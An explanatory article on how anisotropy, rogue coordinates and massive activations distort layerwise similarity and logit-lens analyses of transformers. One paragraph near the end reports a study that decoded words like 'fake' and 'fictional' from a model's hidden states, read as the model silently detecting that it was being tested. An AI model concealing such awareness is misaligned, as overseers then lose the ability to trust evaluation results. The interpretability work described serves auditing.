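# Anisotropy and baseline artifacts in layerwise similarity analyses of transformers

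## What do researchers compare when they compare transformer layers?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It turns text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. Training determines what each layer does, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They often do this by measuring how similar the vectors are at each depth or by decoding the vectors into words. Much of what researchers believe about how language models work internally is based on these analyses, including the idea that middle layers handle meaning while the last layers handle wording.

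Either method can produce an artifact, a result that comes from the measure rather than the model.

### One token's path through the model

A decoder-only transformer, the design used in GPT models, predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. To process the prompt "The capital of France is", the software splits it into tokens and looks up each token's starting vector, called its embedding, in a table. All embeddings in a model have the same number of coordinates, from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in the largest.

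Now follow the last token, "is". Each layer computes a vector and adds it to the vector already at that position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two blocks that do this work. An attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, so that something about "France" can reach the position of "is". A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. The combined output of the two blocks is the layer's update. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $u_\ell$ is the update of layer $\ell$, then

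$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell .$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, and the running sum at that position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

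Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The mean in LayerNorm is taken over the coordinates of a single vector, so it is different from the average hidden state of many tokens. Modern models normalise only the input to each block, not the residual stream itself, so hidden states need not average to zero across tokens or keep a constant length from layer to layer.

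After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that gives every item in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

In a competent model "Paris" receives most of the probability.

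At the position of "is", the first vector encodes little more than the current token, and the last encodes a prediction of the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on decoding hidden states, describes the layers in between as gradually enriching the residual stream with the results of the model's computation. Because every hidden state has the same number of coordinates, researchers can compute a similarity between any two of them, or multiply any of them by the unembedding. However, a given direction may not carry the same information in layer 3 as in layer 30.

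### Cosine similarity and KL divergence

Most comparisons of hidden states use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} .$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Take $a = (1, 0, 3)$ and $b = (0, 1, 3)$. The products of their matching entries are 0, 0 and 9, and each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine is 9/10, or 0.9. Doubling $a$ to $(2, 0, 6)$ leaves the cosine at 0.9, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

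The example also shows that a single coordinate can produce a high score. The third coordinate contributes all of the 0.9, and without it the cosine of $a$ and $b$ would be 0. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used the same breakdown on real models to measure how much each coordinate contributes to an average score.

Researchers compare probability distributions with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is the average number of extra bits that a code designed for $q$ needs to record outcomes drawn from $p$. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1 and the approximation gives it 1/8, the divergence is 3 bits. Researchers use it to measure how far a decoded hidden state is from the model's final output. Timkey and van Schijndel used it to measure how much the output changes when they set one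 coordinate to zero.

### Three kinds of layerwise claim

Some studies run different inputs through a model and compare their hidden states at the same layer. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct reasoning problems in English and the same problems in other languages, such as Chinese and Hindi. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the last-token hidden states for two language versions of the same problem, averaging over 1,000 random draws. The similarity rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell near the output. Pairs of different problems in the same language showed the opposite pattern, with the lowest similarity in the middle layers. Shao and colleagues inferred that early layers turn language into concepts, middle layers reason with those concepts,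 and final layers turn the result back into text.

Other studies keep the input fixed and compare its hidden states at different layers. Shao and colleagues also did this, measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the next layer's. They found values above 0.95 in the later part of the reasoning stage and classified those layers as "idle", reasoning that a layer adds little if its output nearly matches its input. The residual stream complicates this inference because each hidden state is a sum that includes the previous one, so some similarity between neighbouring layers is due to the architecture.

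Researchers make a third kind of claim when they decode hidden states into words. The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. Wendler and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Shao and colleagues, used it on models generating non-English text. The decoded tokens first resembled English and switched to the target language only in the last few layers.

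Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. If the hidden states of a French and a Hindi question are close together in layer 15, that does not show that layer 15 represents the question in English, since the cosine would be just as high if the shared representation belonged to no language. A small change between layers 15 and 16 may still be important. The top decoded word can also switch from one layer to the next after a very small movement of the vector, if two words had nearly equal scores.

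### Why a score needs a baseline

*Human Genomic Variation*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, gives 99.6% as the average similarity between any two people's genomes. If a laboratory finds that two people's genomes are 99.6% identical, that is therefore no evidence that they are related. Forensic DNA profiling has instead relied on short repeated stretches that vary a lot between individuals, which in effect sets aside what everybody shares.

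The 99.6% is a baseline, the score a measure gives when the relation under study is absent. A score is informative only when compared with that baseline. Ethayarajh (2019) applied this point to language models in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measuring how much a word's hidden state changes from one sentence to another by the average cosine similarity between occurrences of the same word. If that average is 0.95 and two random words score 0, the model represents the word almost identically everywhere and context hardly matters. But if two random words score 0.99, the same average means that context matters a great deal, because occurrences of the same word are less alike than unrelated words are.

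High baselines like this occur in practice. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that the average cosine between random pairs in CodeLlama, a model for programming, ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 depending on the layer. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports values from 0.491 to 0.997 for the same kind of quantity across twelve small language models, each measured at the model's best layer. Each layer of each model therefore needs its own baseline. Raw scores can also rise with depth because the baseline rises, even if the relation of interest doesn't change.

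The unrelated pairs used as a baseline should resemble the related pairs in every other respect, including length, which is easy to overlook. Many studies average the hidden states of all tokens in a text before comparing texts. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that when hidden states share a common direction, the cosine similarity between these averages grows with text length, regardless of content. Short unrelated pairs would therefore be a poor baseline for long translation pairs.

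For their cross-language result, Shao and colleagues compared one problem in two languages, and two problems in one language. Their main experiment omits the most direct baseline, two different problems in two different languages, which would share only the model, the layer and the type of task. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the plateau's height comes from shared content. The omission does not invalidate the result, because a direction common to all hidden states would tend to raise both curves in the middle layers, and one of them fell.

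Comparing a score with a baseline can also make useful information look absent. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, describes how Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for parts of the United States in 1884. Of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley had correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, all of which the constant forecast would have missed. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of the information in his forecasts. Similarly, a cosine between hidden states that is no higher than the baseline may reflect a weakness of cosine similarity, not an absence of information in the vectors.

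### Three artifacts and what depends on them

Three artifacts recur in layerwise analyses. Hidden states may share a common direction, which raises the cosine similarity of every pair, related or not. A few coordinates with extreme values may dominate the score, so that it hardly reflects the rest of the vector. The unembedding, which normally receives only final hidden states, may not fit earlier layers, where the model can encode the same information along other directions. In the example with $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$, the third coordinate causes the first two problems at once, and this can also happen in real models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) traces the mismatch with the unembedding, which is a separate problem, to the logit lens's assumption that a concept in an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

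Many conclusions depend on the size of these effects. Ethayarajh concluded from cosine similarities that upper layers represent words in a more context-specific way, while Timkey and van Schijndel argued that the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers came from a few coordinates. Recent claims that different languages converge inside multilingual models rely on averaged cosines. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* says that this measure cannot distinguish such convergence from a difference in token counts, but does not call the convergence illusory.

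Developers also use the scores to choose which layers to remove when they want a smaller model. A popular rule ranks each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output. Researchers have used the same rule to argue that reasoning tasks need more layers than factual ones. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that the rule poorly predicts the damage from removing a layer. In OLMo, an open language model, layer 16 looks nearly irrelevant by cosine similarity but is critical to the model's performance. Shao and colleagues use their stages to choose which layers to update when adapting a model to a task.

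Safety researchers also decode hidden states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports finding words such as "fake" and "fictional" when decoding the hidden states of a model under evaluation, a sign that the model had detected the test without mentioning it. The paper used the Jacobian lens, which is a successor to the logit lens and is designed to correct for changes in encoding between layers. An auditor who relies on such readings needs to know whether a word comes from the hidden state or from the decoder, and whether a layer with no readable words lacks the information or encodes it in a form the decoder can't read.

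## Why do unrelated hidden states have high cosine similarity?

In most transformers, the hidden states at a given layer form a cloud some distance from the origin, so they all lie in roughly the same direction from it. Two hidden states can therefore have a high cosine similarity even if their tokens are unrelated. Researchers still disagree about what causes this offset.

### How strong is the effect?

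A set of vectors is isotropic if it has no preferred direction, and anisotropic if it has one. Ethayarajh measured the anisotropy of a layer as the expected cosine similarity between the hidden states of two randomly chosen word occurrences, $x$ and $y$:

$$A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(y))\big] .$$

The average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words is 0 if their vectors are isotropic and 1 if all the vectors point the same way. Ethayarajh estimated it from 1,000 randomly sampled words in short texts from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. The models were GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads context on both sides of a word) and ELMo, an older recurrent network without self-attention. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT was more anisotropic in its second-to-last layer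 than in its last. The only isotropic layer in the three models was ELMo's input layer, which encodes a word's spelling without its context. Ethayarajh inferred that anisotropy is inherent to representing words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

Timkey and van Schijndel later repeated the measurement with 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in passages of 128 tokens. They found cosine similarities of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer and 0.640 in the layer before. Among the other models they tested, the maximum ranged from 0.506 in BERT to 0.981 in XLNet. For Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, the values were only 0.130 and 0.104.

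The estimates also depend on which tokens a study samples. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in the first position of their texts, compared with 0.623 between tokens in other positions. First tokens carry more weight in samples of short texts, since they make up 10% of a ten-token sentence but less than 1% of a 128-token passage.

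If two vectors with $d$ coordinates point in independent random directions, their cosine is a sum of $d$ small products, about half of them positive and half negative. These mostly cancel, and more completely as $d$ grows, so the cosine has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, the standard deviation is 0.036, and about 95% of random pairs would fall between −0.07 and 0.07. An average of 0.6 between unrelated hidden states therefore cannot be due to chance.

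### A shared mean is enough

Suppose that a hidden state is the sum of the layer's average hidden state $\mu$ and a deviation $e$ that is specific to the token. For two unrelated tokens, $h = \mu + e$ and $h' = \mu + e'$, and their dot product is

$$h \cdot h' = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \mu \cdot e' + e \cdot \mu + e \cdot e' .$$

The last three terms average to zero, because the deviations average to zero and the two tokens are independent. The expected squared length of a hidden state is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Dividing the expected dot product by this squared length gives

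$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(h,h')] \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1+r^2}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma}{\lVert\mu\rVert} .$$

If the mean hidden state has length 2 and a typical deviation from it has length 1, the expected cosine between two hidden states is about 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8, even though their deviations are unrelated. This formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, and it is most accurate when all hidden states have similar lengths. It holds whether the mean is spread over all coordinates or concentrated in a few, as it was in the transformers that Timkey and van Schijndel tested.

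In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) published measurements that we can put into the formula. They averaged all hidden states of each of the 1,000 most common token types (vocabulary entries such as "October" or "was") at every layer, then measured how far these averages lay from their common mean. The table shows some of their values for GPT-2, with the cosine the formula gives for each ratio.

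| GPT-2 layer | Length of the mean | Average distance from the mean | Ratio | Cosine from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

A ratio of about 0.8, typical of layers 1 to 9, gives a cosine of about 0.61, close to the 0.6 that Ethayarajh measured. The final ratio of 0.3 gives 0.92, which lies between the two estimates for the last layer. In layer 11, however, the formula gives 0.82, while Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.640. Some overestimation is expected because averaging all occurrences of a word such as "October" removes the differences between them. The table therefore understates the variance of individual hidden states and tends to overstate their cosine, so the close match in the middle layers may be partly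 luck.

The table also shows that token types move apart between layers 1 and 12 even as their cosine similarity rises. Their average distance from the mean more than quadruples, but the mean vector's length grows faster, by a factor of about eleven, so the vectors point in more similar directions.

A longer mean vector does not raise the cosine if the spread grows in proportion. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, Adler and colleagues found that the mean's length grew from 114.5 in layer 14 to 424.3 in layer 26, but the ratio of spread to mean length stayed between 0.61 and 0.75. For those ratios, the formula gives cosines between 0.64 and 0.73, with no clear trend across layers.

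### Where does the shared mean come from?

The oldest explanation starts with rare words. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, studied models that use one table both as the input embeddings and as the unembedding, an arrangement known as weight tying. Training raises the probability $p_y$ of the correct next word $y$. For a final hidden state $h$, a training step moves the output vector $w_j$ of word $j$ in proportion to

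$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial w_j} = (\mathbf{1}[j=y] - p_j)\,h ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The correct word's vector moves towards the hidden state and every other vector moves away from it. A rare word is almost never correct, so nearly all of its steps lead away from the hidden states of other words. All rare words receive nearly the same pushes and end up close together.

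Gao and colleagues proved that if some direction points away from every hidden state, the vector of a word that never occurs in the training text grows without limit along such a direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all, excludes the origin. They argued that layer normalisation makes this condition likely. In a translation model they trained, almost all pairs of word embeddings had a positive cosine. When they added a penalty on the similarity between embeddings, the embeddings spread out and the model's predictions improved.

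*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training reduced the clustering of all embeddings, including those of common tokens. This intervention is good evidence that rare tokens cause embeddings to cluster, but it doesn't explain why hidden states in the middle of a network have high cosine similarity. The proof by Gao and colleagues even assumes that the final hidden states lie on one side of the origin, which is close to what needs explaining here.

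Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-word account on models to which it should not apply. Some were language models that read and predict single characters or bytes, so they have no long list of rare words. All of these language models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and the purely character- or byte-based ones seemed even more anisotropic than the others. Transformers for speech had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, whereas most convolutional networks, an older design for images, were close to isotropic.

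Godey and colleagues proposed that self-attention causes this similarity. In self-attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. They added the same random vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer block. As they made this vector longer, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. The block's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. In checkpoints saved during the training of BERT models, the average query and the average key drifted along a common axis, in the same or opposite directions, while attention sharpened. On this account, training favours sharp attention, and a shared mean arises along with it.

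The evidence for the last step is weaker. The drift and the sharpening happened together, but that does not show that either caused the other. Adding a constant vector to all keys changes every attention score of a given query by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. The drift can therefore sharpen attention only if keys differ from one another along the direction of the average query.

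Several counterexamples suggest that neither cause is sufficient. Two of the vision transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, MiT and ViT, use self-attention but had average cosines near zero or low in all layers. The most direct counterexamples are the larger models in Pythia, a suite of open language models, which *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found to be nearly isotropic. These models have both proposed causes, since they use self-attention and were trained with a softmax over a vocabulary full of rare tokens. Machina and Mercer attributed the isotropy to the learned parameters of the final LayerNorm. This explanation covers the model's final output but does not address earlier layers.

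Anisotropy does not seem to require self-attention either. Ethayarajh found it in ELMo, which has no self-attention, and Gao and colleagues saw clustered embeddings in a recurrent translation model.

Later training can also change the average cosine considerably. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Sheared-Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, that had the same vocabulary and basic architecture but different training. One version had received extra training so that its tokens could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They expected this to lower the average cosine, but it was higher in every layer. Further training to tell sentences apart lowered the average cosine with unlabelled text and raised it with labelled pairs.

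The version trained on labelled pairs was the most anisotropic, but Feng and colleagues found that hidden states from models trained this way were generally the best for predicting properties of words. High anisotropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost information.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, argue that training amplifies directions already prominent in the hidden states. They extracted a small set of such directions at various points in training. These directions captured more of the gradient (the signal that updates the model), and more of the gradient's own anisotropy, than control sets of the same size. Such feedback could make a small initial bias grow, whatever its origin. But they measured gradients, so we cannot tell from their result how much of the average cosine similarity in a given layer comes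 from this process.

The evidence suggests that anisotropy has several causes, whose importance varies between models. Rare tokens are the cause with the best experimental support, but only for embeddings. No current theory predicts how anisotropic a new model will be, so researchers have to measure the baseline.

### Does anisotropy rise, fall or peak with depth?

Average cosine similarity changes across layers in different ways in different models. In GPT-2 it is fairly flat for most layers and rises at the end. Feng and colleagues found that it rose steadily through most of BERT. In the Llama models they studied, it jumped in the second layer, dropped back, stayed stable through the middle layers and, in most versions, rose again towards the end.

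Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, reported something quite different. In decoder-only models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, anisotropy followed a bell-shaped curve with its peak in the middle layers. In encoders such as BERT it was roughly even across layers. These results seem to contradict the others, but Razzhigaev and colleagues used another measure. They subtracted the layer's mean from every hidden state and then calculated what share of the remaining variance lies along the single most important direction:

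$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} ,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centred data, which describe its spread along perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The average cosine depends mainly on the mean, which this measure removes at the start.

Average cosine and the top direction's share of the variance can give opposite results when used to measure anisotropy. Consider a hypothetical set of vectors whose mean has length 3 and whose total variance of 1 is spread evenly over 100 directions. The average cosine is 9/10, which indicates high anisotropy, but the top direction holds only 1% of the variance, which indicates almost none. In a second set, the mean is zero and every vector lies on the same line, with half pointing each way. The top direction holds all of the variance, but the average cosine is about 0 because pairs with a cosine of 1 balance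 pairs with a cosine of −1.

Unusually long vectors also affect the measures differently. Cosine similarity ignores length, so each pair of tokens counts equally, whereas a vector's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its length. If one token in 100 has a vector 100 times as long as the rest, always in the same direction, such tokens appear in only about 2% of random pairs, but their direction holds about 99% of the variance. Real models produce extreme values at a few tokens, typically the first one, and these values could account for part of the bell-shaped curve.

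Machina and Mercer's finding of isotropy in Pythia may be compatible with the results of Razzhigaev and colleagues, whose own measure rose during the training of Pythia-2.8B and then leveled off. Bernas and colleagues note that some published conclusions about isotropy depend on fragile metrics. A study that compares cosines needs a baseline of unrelated pairs even when the variance share is low, because a layer with a share of 1% can still give such pairs a cosine of 0.9.

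## How can a few coordinates decide a similarity score?

Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet have values so large that they dominate cosine similarity. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions. Larger and newer language models contain even more extreme values, but often at only a few tokens. How much these values distort a similarity score depends on the model, the layer and the tokens in the sample.

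### One term per coordinate

For two hidden states $a$ and $b$, coordinate $i$ contributes

$$c_i(a,b) = \frac{a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

to the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each contribution over their random pairs of tokens. Dividing by the average cosine then gives each coordinate's share of the anisotropy. All four models have 768 coordinates, so with equal contributions each share would be 0.13%.

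In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate contributed 76% of the average cosine similarity, and the top three together contributed 97%. A single coordinate contributed 88% in layer 11 of BERT and 73% in layer 7 of RoBERTa. The share was highest in XLNet, at 99.0% in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. In the static models, the largest share of any one coordinate was 3% for Word2Vec and 11% for GloVe.

A few coordinates can decide a cosine similarity if their values are much larger than the rest. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate has an average value of 180. The other 767 have an average of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so their squares add up to roughly 460, compared with 32,400 for the top coordinate. Two tokens with typical values in that coordinate will have a cosine of about 0.99, even if their other coordinates are unrelated.

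Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates and is not a property of the whole space. After they removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine was no higher than 0.25 in any layer of the four models. That is a large drop, but 0.25 is still well above what chance would produce with 763 coordinates, so a weaker common direction may remain.

### Do the same coordinates decide which pairs look similar?

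A coordinate can account for much of the average cosine without affecting comparisons between pairs. Suppose the third coordinate is 3 in every vector. It raises all the scores by similar amounts, and the differences between the scores come from the other coordinates. Now suppose it is 3 for half of the tokens and −3 for the rest. Its average contribution is zero, but it almost completely determines which pairs score high. For example, $(1,0,3)$ and $(0,1,3)$ have a cosine of 0.9, while $(1,0,3)$ and $(0,1,-3)$ have a cosine of −0.9.

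Timkey and van Schijndel therefore computed the cosine of every pair with all coordinates and again without the top contributors, then correlated the two sets of scores. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the proportion of the variance in the full scores that the reduced scores explain. The closer it is to 0, the more the removed coordinates determined which pairs looked similar.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
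|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.61 | 32% | 67% | 0.990 | 0.899 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.22 | 79% | 80% | 0.580 | 0.568 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 2 | 0.63 | 86% | 97% | 0.584 | 0.141 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.70 | 67% | 95% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
| XLNet, layer 2 | 0.05 | 4% | 9% | 1.000 | 0.987 |
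| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 0.124 | 0.150 |

In layer 11 of BERT, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changes which pairs look similar. In XLNet's last layer, the $r^2$ between similarity scores before and after removing one coordinate is just 0.028. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates contribute nearly equally to the similarity score. Removing one leaves the scores almost unchanged because the other two remain, so the scores' dependence on these coordinates becomes clear only when all three are removed.

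Timkey and van Schijndel also list results for removing five coordinates. For the static models, $r^2$ remained high, at 0.988 for Word2Vec and 0.930 for GloVe. The transformer values are identical to those for removing three coordinates in every layer, which looks like a copying error, so they add no information.

According to the paper's summary, a few coordinates drive the variation in later layers but not in earlier ones. This holds for GPT-2, where $r^2$ without the top three stays at 0.68 or higher through layer 8, and for XLNet, where it stays near 0.9 or higher through layer 5. In GPT-2's early layers, the top three coordinates contribute about two thirds of the average cosine, but fairly evenly across pairs, as in the example with a constant 3. The summary fits RoBERTa and BERT less well, since $r^2$ without the top three is already 0.264 after RoBERTa's first layer and falls below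 0.6 in BERT's second layer.

### Massive activations in larger models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a more extreme phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a value in a hidden state a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short text produced about 40,000 values at one layer, and at most four of them were massive.

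These values appear in fixed places. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occur in two other coordinates and only at the first token, whatever that token is. GPT-2 also has them only at the first token. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B also have them at other punctuation marks and at some words with little meaning, such as "and".

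The extreme values also appear and disappear abruptly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them to individual blocks. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds them to the residual stream. The layers in between change those coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the values persist until layer 31 adds nearly the same amounts with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the values appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36.

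For the affected tokens, the feed-forward block that creates the values works roughly as a squaring device. If $\tilde h$ is the normalised input to the block, its output in an affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$u_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. An input with twice as large a component along $s$ produces an output four times as large, so the few tokens that align with $s$ get enormous values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the affected coordinates share almost the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found an even simpler trigger. In the models they studied, one fixed coordinate in the input to this block controls whether a token develops massive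 activations.

In Llama 2 7B, two coordinates account for nearly all of the length of the first token's vector, and their ratio hardly changes from text to text. The first-token vectors of any two texts therefore point in almost the same direction, so their cosine similarity is close to 1. This is probably also why Timkey and van Schijndel found cosines above 0.99 between first tokens in GPT-2.

Averaging a text's hidden states carries the problem over to the average. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others, it outweighs the other 49 tokens of a 50-token text combined, and two unrelated texts will look nearly identical. Leaving out the first token prevents this in Llama 2 13B, but in Llama 2 7B one would also have to leave out the first full stop or line break.

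Massive activations differ from what earlier work called outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at most tokens, such as the one in XLNet that averages 180. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them was a coordinate with massive activations. A model can therefore have both, and leaving out the first token removes only the massive activations.

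### Attention sinks and the middle layers

Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. Normalisation links the two by rescaling each hidden state before the attention block. After rescaling, a vector with two huge coordinates has two sizeable entries and almost nothing elsewhere, so it is nearly the same in every text. The attention block uses this vector to compute the token's key and its value, the vector passed on to tokens that attend to it, so both are also nearly constant.

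In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention scores were mostly negative between ordinary tokens but slightly positive towards tokens with massive activations. The softmax therefore concentrates attention on the tokens with massive activations. For example, a token with a score of 1 receives about 80% of the attention if 99 others each have a score of −5.

A common explanation for attention sinks is that an attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a block) cannot attend to nothing, because its attention weights must add up to 1. It can, however, add almost nothing to the residual stream by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe sinks this way in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as a constant bias, because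 a sink adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. This bias would contribute to the shared mean of ordinary hidden states, but only slightly if value vectors at sinks are close to zero.

Massive activations have a much larger effect on measures based on variance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied the top direction's share of the total squared length of all the hidden states in a text. This resembles the measure of Razzhigaev and colleagues, but without subtracting the mean. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The top direction captures at least as much as the first token's own direction, so

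$$\text{share of the top direction} \ \ge\ \frac{M}{M+R} .$$

This bound is close to 1 when $M$ is much larger than $R$. Across six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the number of directions in use collapsed in the layers where the first token's vector became extremely long. In Llama 3 8B, they then removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The spread over directions, measured as entropy, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

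This experiment is strong evidence that massive activations cause the apparent compression in the middle layers, including much of the bell-shaped curve that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported. The inequality holds even if all tokens except the first point in completely different directions, so it does not support the further proposal by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that models compress information in the middle layers and expand it again near the output. Showing that ordinary tokens become less diverse would require repeating the measurement without the first token.

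The pattern also has exceptions. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the other tokens' vectors shrink. In some of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, attention sinks remained after the intervention removed the compression.

### Are early layers safe?

The 2021 results suggested that cosine similarity was mainly a problem in late layers, at least in GPT-2 and XLNet. In newer models, extreme values appear much earlier and are mostly gone by the output. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge within one layer and keep a stable direction afterward, which reduces the diversity of the hidden states. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that they start between the first layer and about a fifth of the way through the network. The middle layers, where many studies look for shared meaning, therefore have the most extreme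 values.

Part of the difference comes from the measurements, since GPT-2 also has early massive activations. They show up when Timkey and van Schijndel repeat their removal test with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. In layer 8 of GPT-2, removing three coordinates left an $r^2$ of only 0.007, compared with 0.797 for cosine similarity. This is probably because about 1.6% of the random pairs included a first token, and the enormous distances of those pairs dominated the variance.

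In early layers, a few coordinates can therefore distort distances, variances or averages over whole texts even when they barely affect cosines between random tokens. The studies of massive activations report how large the values are, but not what share of the cosine between ordinary tokens they account for, so a researcher still has to compute the shares layer by layer for a new model.

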